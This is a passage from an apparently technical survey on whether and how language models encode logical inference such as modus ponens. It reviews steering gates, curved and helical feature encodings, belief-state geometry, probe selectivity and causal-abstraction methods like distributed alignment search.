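For a fourth rule, "if this is mathematics, reason step by step", adding q to every text improved mathematics answers as much as the gated version did. But it also made other answers about twice as long, whereas the gated version kept them at their normal length.

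The linear version steers a model's behaviour just as well as the version with a threshold. It replaces a matrix W in the model with W + qpᵀ, where qpᵀ is the same kind of product as in M above. Kalajdzievski's explanation is that p · h is close to zero for texts without P, so the model receives only a tiny, harmless amount of q. The threshold therefore seems unnecessary for steering, but it matters for logic, because the two versions differ on what follows when P is false.

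Chen (2023), in *Learning Language Representations with Logical Inductive Bias*, makes this difference explicit. Chen designed a network, FOLNet, whose layers apply if–then clauses. The numbers in it are log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 0 means that both are equally likely. A layer computes the log-odds u of the conclusions from those of the premises, v, by modus ponens:

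u = σ(Kv), with σ(z) = ln(1 + 2eᶻ)

The matrix K records which premises each conclusion needs. The function σ is a smooth curve, not a step. For a single premise P with log-odds z, the formula gives exactly the result of assuming that Q is certain if P is true and has an even chance if P is false. Chen adds that σ is unnecessary when "if" means "if and only if". The table compares the resulting probabilities of Q.

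| Probability of P | Q with the curve σ | Q without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 50.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

The curve leaves Q open when P is false. Without it, a false P would make Q false, which is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The linear version of Kalajdzievski's gate has the same defect in principle, because it subtracts q whenever p · h is negative. In this setting, a one-way conditional needs a non-linear step, even if the premise and conclusion each have their own direction.

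Neither system is evidence about what language models learn, because Kalajdzievski built the gate and Chen designed the network. Each of Kalajdzievski's gates also contains only one conditional, with p and q fixed in advance, whereas a model that applies modus ponens would have to fill them in while reading. In these experiments, q is a behavior, such as refusing, so the rule is more like a standing instruction than an inference from one statement to another.

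### Paths through activation space

*The Geometry of Reasoning* looks for logic in the path that activations take as a model reads an argument step by step. The researchers used 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps each. GPT-5 wrote versions of each on 20 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, which gave 2,430 sequences. For each step t, the researchers averaged the last-layer activations over the words of that step, with the earlier steps as context, to get a point yₜ.

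They then compared the sequences by position, velocity and curvature. Position is the point yₜ, and velocity is the change from the previous step, yₜ − yₜ₋₁. Curvature measures how sharply the path bends, computed as 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three points of the path. The table gives the average similarity between sequences in Qwen3 0.6B, where 1 is a perfect match. For the last column, the researchers put the steps in random order.

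| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language | Same logic, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Position mostly reflects the language. For velocity and especially curvature, shared logic matters more than a shared topic or language. Five other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with up to 8 billion parameters, gave similar figures.

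However, a velocity similarity of 0.17 is small. If a given kind of inference always moved the activation in the same direction, the similarity for that kind of step would be close to 1. The curvature figure is more impressive, but other properties of the texts could produce it. All versions of a structure have the same steps in the same order, so step five may be a long conditional in every version and step six a short conclusion. Sentence length and type probably affect how far the average activation moves. Shuffling the steps would destroy this pattern too, so the shuffled column shows that the order of the steps matters, but it doesn't show that their logic matters. A better control would keep the order and the sentence types but make some of the steps invalid.

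The authors state that their theory does not assign an operation in activation space to any particular rule of inference. They also did not relate the measures to whether a model answers correctly, and they did not intervene on any path. To apply the idea to modus ponens, one would collect the velocities of modus ponens steps in different structures and check whether they are more similar to one another than to the velocities of modus tollens steps.

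### Regions for "and" and "or"

All these proposals require a step to reach a conclusion, but the geometry of the activations can also make a conclusion hold without one. If every activation in the region for "dog" also lies in the region for "animal", then a model that represents Rex as a dog already represents Rex as an animal.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) develops this idea. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with activation v has the attribute if v · d is at least τ. The activations of objects with a given attribute therefore lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the intersection of the half-spaces for its attributes, so "bird of prey" is where "can fly" and "can hunt" overlap. A concept's region lies inside the region of any concept that has only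 some of its attributes. Concepts ordered this way form a lattice if any two have a meet, the largest concept contained in both, and a join, the smallest concept that contains both. Xiong uses the meet for "and" and the join for "or".

Xiong tested this with animals, plants, foods, events and mental concepts from WordNet. GPT-4o supplied the attributes and labelled which objects have them. Xiong then used directions estimated from some objects to recover the attributes of others. The F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were 70 to 83 per cent, compared with 45 to 50 per cent for random directions. Scores for recognising that one concept falls under another were mostly between 60 and 77 per cent.

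The tests of "and" and "or" are less convincing. For "dog" and "wolf", the meet returned "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", none of which is a wolf. For "horse" and "zebra", it returned "pony" and "stallion". The meet seems to find close relatives of the two words. The join for "dog" and "wolf" included "predator" and "animal", as intended, but this is weaker than the logical "or", because a lion is a predator but neither a dog nor a wolf.

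The proposal also covers only lasting relations between categories. The regions for "Mary was there" and "Sue was there" are not nested in general, so a conditional linking them in one text would have to rearrange them for that text alone. Xiong did not test whether this happens. Xiong's "and" also needs several boundaries at once, because the earlier result that one flat boundary is enough assumed features with only two values.

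### How a conclusion stops following

In *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026) asked whether models encode only whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, or also why it does or doesn't. They started from pairs in which the hypothesis follows, such as the premise "The company hired three new engineers last month" and the hypothesis "The company hired new engineers", and changed the hypothesis in one of six ways.

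| Operation | Changed hypothesis | Intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The company did not hire new engineers | Contradiction |
| Opposite | The company fired new engineers | Contradiction |
| Quantity | The company hired no new engineers | Contradiction |
| More general | The company hired new staff | Neutral |
| More specific | The company hired new software engineers | Neutral |
| Sibling term | The company hired new designers | Neutral |

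Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 300 pairs for each operation. Aljaafari and colleagues ran them through four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and subtracted the final-token activation for the original hypothesis from that for the changed one. The differences for each operation defined a four-dimensional subspace. Using projections onto these subspaces, a linear classifier identified the operation with 85 to 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

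Part of this accuracy comes from the labels, since each operation always has the same label. When Aljaafari and colleagues compared only operations with the same label, accuracy averaged 54 per cent for contradictions and 66 per cent for neutral pairs, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The models therefore encode something about the operation beyond the label, but it may be as simple as the presence of "not" or "no". One label in the example is also wrong, because a company that hires engineers does hire staff. If this is typical of the 300 "more general" pairs, the models correctly treated them differently from the other neutral pairs.

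To test whether these differences affect the output, Aljaafari and colleagues added the average difference for an operation to the activation for an unchanged hypothesis. This changed predictions in three of the four models. In Phi-3, adding the negation vector turned up to 96 per cent of the tested pairs into contradictions, but subtracting it from negated hypotheses restored the original answer in at most 28 per cent. Gemma-3-4B had the most distinct subspaces of any model, but adding the average differences had almost no effect on its predictions. A transformation can therefore produce a clear linear pattern in the activations that cannot be used to control the output.

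All six operations in the study are meant to break an inference, and none is an if–then rule, so the study doesn't cover the ways a conclusion can follow from its premises. Its method of comparing examples that share a label would suit modus ponens well. Every argument would be valid, and a classifier would have to distinguish modus ponens from modus tollens when both appear with and without "not".

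## Curved and layered encodings found in neural networks

A single direction suits a property that is either present or absent, or that comes in degrees. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, so a single direction does not suit them, and some language models arrange them in a circle. Researchers have found several other encodings that no single direction captures, including one in small recurrent networks that does not keep its features in separate subspaces. Whether modus ponens could have such an encoding depends on whether a rule of inference has the kind of structure that produces one.

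### Circles for weekdays and months

Two numbers stored side by side may be two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as reducible if its vectors can be rotated and shifted so that the coordinates split into two groups, a and b, that are either independent or form a mixture. One might expect the latitude and longitude of places to be independent, for example. In a mixture, the texts fall into two sets, and b is zero throughout one of them, as when every breed of dog has its own direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it in either way.

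Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured degrees of reducibility with two scores. The first is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. It is high for a circle because a point's horizontal position nearly determines its vertical position. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a thin straight band, which is low for a circle.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension. An autoencoder could rebuild every point on a circle from two directions, but both would have to be active for almost every point. Because active features are penalised, it tends to learn many directions spread around the circle instead, and neighbouring ones have a high cosine similarity. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and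 examined the resulting points. In GPT-2 they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for weekdays and months. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 on a combination of two scores that measure whether a feature can be split into simpler ones.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tests whether models use their circular representations of days and months, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

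| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a circle can exist without helping with this task. In the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to a circle. They then moved the point on the circle, for example from Monday to Thursday, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about Thursday. When they varied the point's distance from the centre in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

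A linear probe can still read some features from a circular encoding. If the seven days of the week lie in order on a circle, a straight line can separate any one day, or any run of neighbouring days such as Saturday and Sunday, from the rest. It cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. Of the 128 possible sets of days, a line can separate 44 from the rest. A probe for "Monday" would therefore succeed on such an encoding without revealing that the days lie on a circle.

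### Curves that make more properties readable

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proposed a general account of these shapes. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the years from 1900 to 1999. Their central hypothesis is that each value corresponds to one direction in activation space and that the correspondence is continuous. If so, the representation must have the same overall shape as the set of values. An interval becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and m separate values become m separate points. These shapes are manifolds, which look flat at a small enough scale.

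The theory also explains why a model might store a number along a curve instead of a line. In the earlier example of a number with the values 1, 2 and 3, no threshold could pick out the middle value. Storing the number z together with its square gives the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which lie on a curve. The weighted sum 4z − z² is 3, 4 and 3 at these points, so a threshold of 3.5 picks out the middle one. Curving a feature through extra dimensions therefore lets later layers read more of its properties with weighted sums.

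Modell and colleagues tested the account on years in GPT-2-small, a model from 2019. Along the curve, the years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distances were harder to match. If the cosine similarity between nearby values depends smoothly on the squared distance between them, through some decreasing function g, their theorem states that

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × distance between the values

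so the two should be proportional. They were not proportional for plain differences between years, because recent years were further apart. On the scale log(2019 − year), the correlation was 0.99. But Modell and colleagues turned to this scale after the simpler one had failed, which makes the fit less impressive than a successful prediction. For dates in the year, the correlation was 0.97, and the fit for colours was weaker. These two results come from an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, not from the activations of a model that writes text.

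### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a mixture of lines and circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as C · B(a), where C is a fitted matrix and

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry increases linearly with a, and each later pair of entries traces a circle, completing one turn each time a increases by T. The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit of a, and the one with T = 2 tracks whether a is even. A line and a circle together make a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also use that term for this version with four circles.

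To test how well the helix fit, they ran GPT-J on one problem, replaced the activation for a number with the fitted vector for a different number, and recorded how much the score of the new answer rose. They compared the helix with the full activation, the directions along which activations vary most, and a polynomial in the number.

| Task | Full activation | Directions of most variation | Helix | Polynomial |
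|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix preserves 86 per cent of the effect of the full activation. For division, multiplication and solving the equation, it does worse than the directions of most variation, so the models probably store something about numbers that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no causal effect, which rules out the possibility that the formula could fit anything.

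The circles are useful for addition because adding numbers amounts to adding angles. If a has the angle α and b the angle β, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b, and later MLPs use that helix to produce the answer. The formula for combining the helices contains products of two stored values, as do the scores that attention heads use to match a premise to an antecedent. Linear tools can find the subspaces that contain the inputs and the result, but the step between them is non-linear.

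GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are older models, but newer and larger ones also have curved representations. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents a running character count on curved manifolds, which attention heads then transform. Lee and colleagues list a spiral for the periodic table in LLaMA-3 70B.

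### Belief states in random sequences

Probabilities are another feature with several dimensions. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a letter at each step. An observer who knows the process but sees only the letters can keep a belief state η, a list with the probability of each hidden state. After the letter x, the belief becomes

η → ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾ · **1**)

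where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and dividing by the sum of the entries makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models with up to 9 billion parameters sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes, chosen because the models learn to predict their next letters well. Linear probes predicted the belief state from the models' activations. For each combination of model and process, the best layer reached an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Probes trained on shuffled beliefs scored very low.

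Some of this fit could have come from simpler information, since activations on sequences of independent letters also predicted beliefs surprisingly well in three of the four families of processes. In two families, however, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than the true next-letter probabilities do. Interventions provide stronger evidence. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations at the last ten letters with those corresponding to other beliefs, the predictions shifted to match the new beliefs, but this did not happen with random beliefs. The results were weaker or absent in the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B.

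The belief states that a process can reach may form an intricate shape, but a linear map recovers that shape from the network's activations, so each probability in a belief state has its own direction. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports substantial curvature for a related quantity, the model's estimate of features such as the mean of a distribution, even where a linear probe works locally. An encoding can therefore look flat or curved depending on whether researchers describe a belief by its probabilities or by summary numbers such as the mean.

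### A code that stores position by size

In all these cases a feature occupies a subspace of its own. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a text token by token and keep everything in a single vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs and make its vector smaller for later positions, whereas a linear code would give each position its own subspace.

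A linear probe can fail to read a layered encoding. Suppose a network stores two symbols, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, as the single activation x₁ + 0.2x₂.

| First symbol | Second symbol | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.8 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.2 |

A threshold at 0 reads the first symbol, but the second alternates along the line, so no single threshold can read it. Subtracting the first symbol leaves 0.2 or −0.2, and a threshold at 0 can then read the second. The GRU similarly outputs the symbol with the largest vector, takes that output as its next input and removes it from the stored vector, so that it can read the next symbol. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

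They tested three explanations by trying to change one symbol in the stored vector and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The first two edits replace a subspace, and the third adds the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled for the position. The results are percentages.

| Size of the stored vector | Sequences repeated correctly | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair of neighbours | Scaled symbol vectors |
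|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The scaled edit also works in large networks, which do have a linear subspace for each position, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses a layered code. For the small networks, the evidence is that both linear edits failed and the scaled one succeeded. An edit without the exponential decay from position to position reached only 21 per cent. On networks of size 64, linear probes and small neural networks both failed to decode the whole sequence at once, and only probes that decoded one symbol at a time succeeded. A standard non-linear probe could therefore also miss such an encoding.

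The evidence is limited to small networks of an older type on an artificial task, and the layered code appears only where space is short. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers might develop similar codes, because they store a vast number of features in activations of limited size, but did not test this. A transformer has less need for such a code, since it keeps a separate activation for every token and attention heads can look any of them up. The code also has to be read in order, whereas a model that applies modus ponens must be able to find whichever conditional matches the second premise, including one in the middle of the text.

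### Whether a circle refutes the hypothesis

Whether these findings refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. If the strong form of the hypothesis claims that every feature is a single direction, the weekday circle is a counterexample. Lee and colleagues count the circle, the helix and the layered code as counterexamples, and Kantamneni and Tegmark present the helix as evidence against the strongest form.

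Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper that popularised the linear representation hypothesis, took a different view in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah wrote that the original definition had combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they are mathematically linear, meaning that they combine by addition and that a longer vector represents a more intense feature. Olah considers the second claim much deeper, because most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features, but nonlinear features would reopen basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights.

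The weekday circle meets both requirements. It lies in a plane that can be added to the planes of other features. Engels and colleagues also found that the direction of greatest variation usually corresponds to the circle's radius, so the whole arrangement resembles a cone. Each day is a ray from the tip, and moving along the ray changes how strongly the day is present but not which day it is. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, and use "non-linear" in their title only for features with more than one dimension.

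Olah also proposed testing whether such a shape is one feature or several that occur together by checking whether intermediate values lie in between. For example, if midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, this supports a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found something close to this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lies nearer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" nearer to Tuesday.

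The layered code combines symbols by addition, but it fails Olah's requirement that a vector's length represent intensity, because making a symbol's vector longer moves the symbol to an earlier position in the sequence. Any direction also cuts across several positions, and no rotation can assign the positions to separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues therefore present the code as a counterexample to the strong form, and they quote Olah's remark about reopened questions to argue for taking such cases seriously.

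In language models, circular encodings make little difference to the main methods, as long as researchers look for subspaces and not only single directions. A layered code would make a large difference, but so far there is no evidence that one occurs in a transformer. In the comments on *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith wrote that people commonly try to rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely. Smith would count any mechanism that is hard to express in terms of directions with specific functions as evidence against the hypothesis. A commenter asked whether transformer MLPs are already examples.

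### Cycles, orders and probabilities in logic

Weekdays and months are cyclic, years and character counts are ordered, and numbers are both. Belief states are lists of probabilities. In each case, some values are closer together than others, and the geometry of the activations reflects this structure. By contrast, the classical rules of inference have no natural order, and validity has only two values. According to Modell and colleagues, a feature with two values is represented as two points, which always lie on a line.

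The closest logical counterpart of weekday arithmetic is the exclusive or on which validity depends. It is addition modulo 2, just as "two days from Monday" is addition modulo 7. On a circle, its two possible results are half a turn apart, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second coordinate is always 0, so the circle collapses to a single direction. The formula for adding angles then reduces to cos α cos β, which is the product a × s from the table of the four forms.

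The four forms together do not need a curved feature either. Kean and Boix-Adsera made every combination of the two codes occur equally often, so neither code predicts the other. By the definition of Engels and colleagues, a square built from these codes is reducible to two separate features. The activations that Bertolazzi and colleagues plotted in three dimensions also look like clusters. In Qwen2.5-32B, arguments that the model judged valid separate from those it judged invalid only in later layers. Many lie close to the boundary when the model answers directly, but the clusters are tighter when it reasons in writing first. A position along a line is enough to encode how confident a model is in its verdict.

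*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a reason to expect linear encodings in logic. A model has to check whether premises are true before it can draw a conclusion, so the layers that do the checking need linear access to the truth values. This is a conjecture, and other layers could hold the same truth values in another form.

Probability is the only kind of structure on the list that logic shares. Suppose a reader gives equal probability to four cases: both Mary and Sue were at the wedding, only Mary was, only Sue was, or neither was. The conditional "If Mary was there, Sue was there" excludes the case in which only Mary went, so each of the others now has a probability of one third. The second premise then excludes further cases.

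| Second premise | Both | Only Mary | Only Sue | Neither | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary was there | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sue was certainly there |
| Sue was not there | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | Mary was certainly not there |
| Sue was there | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | Mary may have been there |
| Mary was not there | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | Sue may have been there |

The two valid forms lead to certainty, and the two fallacies do not. A model with such a belief state would apply modus ponens without a separate rule, by excluding cases and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The probability that Sue was there is the sum of two entries in the belief state, so a linear probe could read it. The rescaling is a division, so it is not linear. Balcells and colleagues found belief states for random letters, but nobody seems to have looked for them in arguments with premises. Their probing method would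 carry over, because the correct belief after every sentence is known.

A search of research up to December 2026 found no circular, curved or layered encoding of modus ponens, validity or any other inference pattern in a language model. The closest result is the shared curvature of reasoning paths in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, which adopts Modell and colleagues' theory. But a path can bend sharply even if every feature in the space is a straight direction, so this result does not show that any rule has a curved encoding. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) also studies the shape of reasoning paths, in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but it compares law, science, code and mathematics rather than rules of inference.

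Few researchers have looked for such encodings of logic, so the lack of a finding is only weak evidence that none exist. Engels and colleagues tested their groups of features only in planes and found few interpretable ones. They are unsure whether others need more dimensions, their grouping was too crude, or few exist. Their method would be easy to apply to logic. One could train a sparse autoencoder on a model that judges arguments well, keep the groups of directions that are active on the four argument forms, and check whether any group is irreducible. The arguments would have to vary in something that could produce a curve, such as the number of steps in a chain of conditionals or the probability of the premises, because the four forms alone could produce only four clusters.

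## Why success with a non-linear method proves little

Training a stronger probe is an obvious way to look for a non-linear encoding of an inference rule, but the probe's success is weak evidence that the encoding exists. If a small neural network separates valid arguments from fallacies at a layer where a linear probe fails, the model may encode validity non-linearly, or the network may have learned to compute validity itself from other information in that layer.

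A non-linear probe can work out validity itself with very little computation. Suppose a layer stores only two codes, each 1 or −1: a for whether the second premise concerns the antecedent, and s for whether it affirms its clause. A probe that squares one weighted sum can compute (a + s)², which is 4 for modus ponens and modus tollens and 0 for the two fallacies. The probe classifies all four forms correctly, although the model has never combined the two facts. A larger probe needs even less from the model. If a network can learn to judge arguments from their words, it can also learn to judge them from the first layer's activations, which still contain the words.

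### Control tasks and selectivity

In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained it on a control task, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe for verb tense scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 45 per cent on the random ones, while a neural network probe scores 97 and 75. The neural network is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 22 points, compared with 50 for the linear probe.

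*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) measured selectivity in 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, across six languages. It compared linear probes with neural networks of 64 hidden units. On average, the linear probes were more selective in early, middle and late layers. For grammatical endings such as plurals and past tenses, the linear probes were mostly at least 90 per cent accurate, with a selectivity of 40 to 60 points. For a word's base form ("walk" for "walked"), the neural networks were slightly more accurate but less selective, and selectivity was close to zero for both kinds of probe.

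These results favour linear probes for grammatical endings, but they provide little evidence about features with curved encodings. When a linear probe already reads a feature well, a neural network can improve accuracy only slightly on the real task, though it can still do much better on the random labels.

Random labels also detect only memorisation. A probe that computes (a + s)² memorises nothing and works on arguments about any flugel, so Hewitt and Liang's control would not expose it. A better control for validity, suggested earlier, is to train the probe on the exclusive or of two irrelevant facts about the same arguments. If the activations had no noise and every combination were equally common, the probes would have the following accuracy, in per cent.

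| What the layer stores | Linear probe, validity | Linear probe, control | Neural network, validity | Neural network, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, s and the two irrelevant facts | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, plus validity along a direction | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, plus validity in a curved form | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The linear probe identifies the layer that stores validity along a direction. The neural network probe has a selectivity of zero in all three cases. No column distinguishes a model that stores only the information needed to compute validity from one that encodes validity non-linearly. Researchers have to change the activations to tell these two apart.

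### Rotating, swapping and checking

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method for this, distributed alignment search. It tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The criterion, called causal abstraction, is that changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network. The method has five steps:

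1. Write down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "the second premise matches the antecedent".
2. Run the network on two texts, the base and the source, and record their activations at one layer.
3. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R, then replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers.
5. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give for the base text if its variable had the value from the source text.

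Gradient descent adjusts R to make the outputs match, while the network's weights stay fixed. The share of swaps that give the predicted result is the interchange intervention accuracy, called swap accuracy below. If the columns of U are the k directions that R moves into the first k coordinates, a swap replaces the base activation h with h + UUᵀ(h′ − h), where h′ is the source activation.

The rotation is necessary because a variable may not line up with individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", the calculation behind a single modus ponens. Let p be 1 if a text contains the conditional about Mary and Sue, and let q be 1 if it states that Mary was there. The network rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees to get h₁ and h₂, and outputs "yes", meaning Sue was there, if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. When q is 1, changing p from 0 to 1 should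 change the output to "yes".

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Sue was there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: p = 0, q = 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | No |
| Source: p = 1, q = 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | No |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | Yes |

Swapping the neuron h₁ fails to give the answer the algorithm predicts. Rotating by −20 degrees recovers p and q as separate coordinates, and swapping the p coordinate then gives the predicted answer.

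Geiger and colleagues also trained a network to detect whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. This task has the same exclusive-or structure as validity. The search found directions for "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" with a swap accuracy of up to 100 per cent, while a search limited to groups of individual neurons reached 60 per cent. The researchers then tried to split the variable for the first pair into parts that store the objects themselves, but failed because the network had stored the relation between them.

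A second experiment had a different outcome. It used BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether a sentence about a taxi entails the same sentence about a car. A subspace for "the first word entails the second" had perfect swap accuracy, but it split almost perfectly (97 to 98 per cent) into one part for each word. It therefore stored "taxi" and "car" rather than the relation between them. A subspace that seems to represent "the premise matches the antecedent" could likewise be storing the two clauses before the model compares them. Any claimed modus ponens variable would be worth testing for such a split.

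### Any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if one replaces the rotation R with an arbitrary invertible function φ. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a linear map, and a curved encoding would need a curved one. They proved that an unrestricted φ can match any algorithm to any network, under five assumptions:

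- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to contain the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. The proof works because φ can act as a lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so φ can identify the input, write the algorithm's variable into one set of coordinates and put the remaining information in the others. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the new combination to an activation that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

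Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that gradient descent can find such maps. They used invertible neural networks as φ on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the two names recur. Swap accuracy was 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size, which cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task.

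Less flexible maps were more informative. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Training seems to put the relevant information into a form that simple maps can use. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may be partly learning the task themselves.

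A linear map may miss a curved encoding, but an unrestricted map will find an encoding wherever it is applied. Earlier researchers faced the same dilemma with probes and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never resolved it.

### Two algorithms for the same verdicts

A model that judges the four argument forms correctly could be using either of two algorithms. Algorithm A checks whether the second premise concerns the antecedent and whether it affirms the clause it concerns, and answers "valid" if both are true or both are false. Algorithm B checks for modus ponens and for modus tollens, and answers "valid" if it finds either. Only B has a variable for modus ponens. Because the two algorithms always give the same verdict, we can't determine from the model's answers which one it uses.

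Algorithms A and B lead to different predictions about swaps. In the table, the base argument affirms the consequent. In algorithm A, the swap copies the value of "concerns the antecedent" from the source, and in algorithm B it copies the value of "is modus ponens".

| Source argument | New verdict under A | New verdict under B |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Valid | Valid |
| Modus tollens | Invalid | Invalid |
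| Denying the antecedent | Valid | Invalid |
| Affirming the consequent | Invalid | Invalid |

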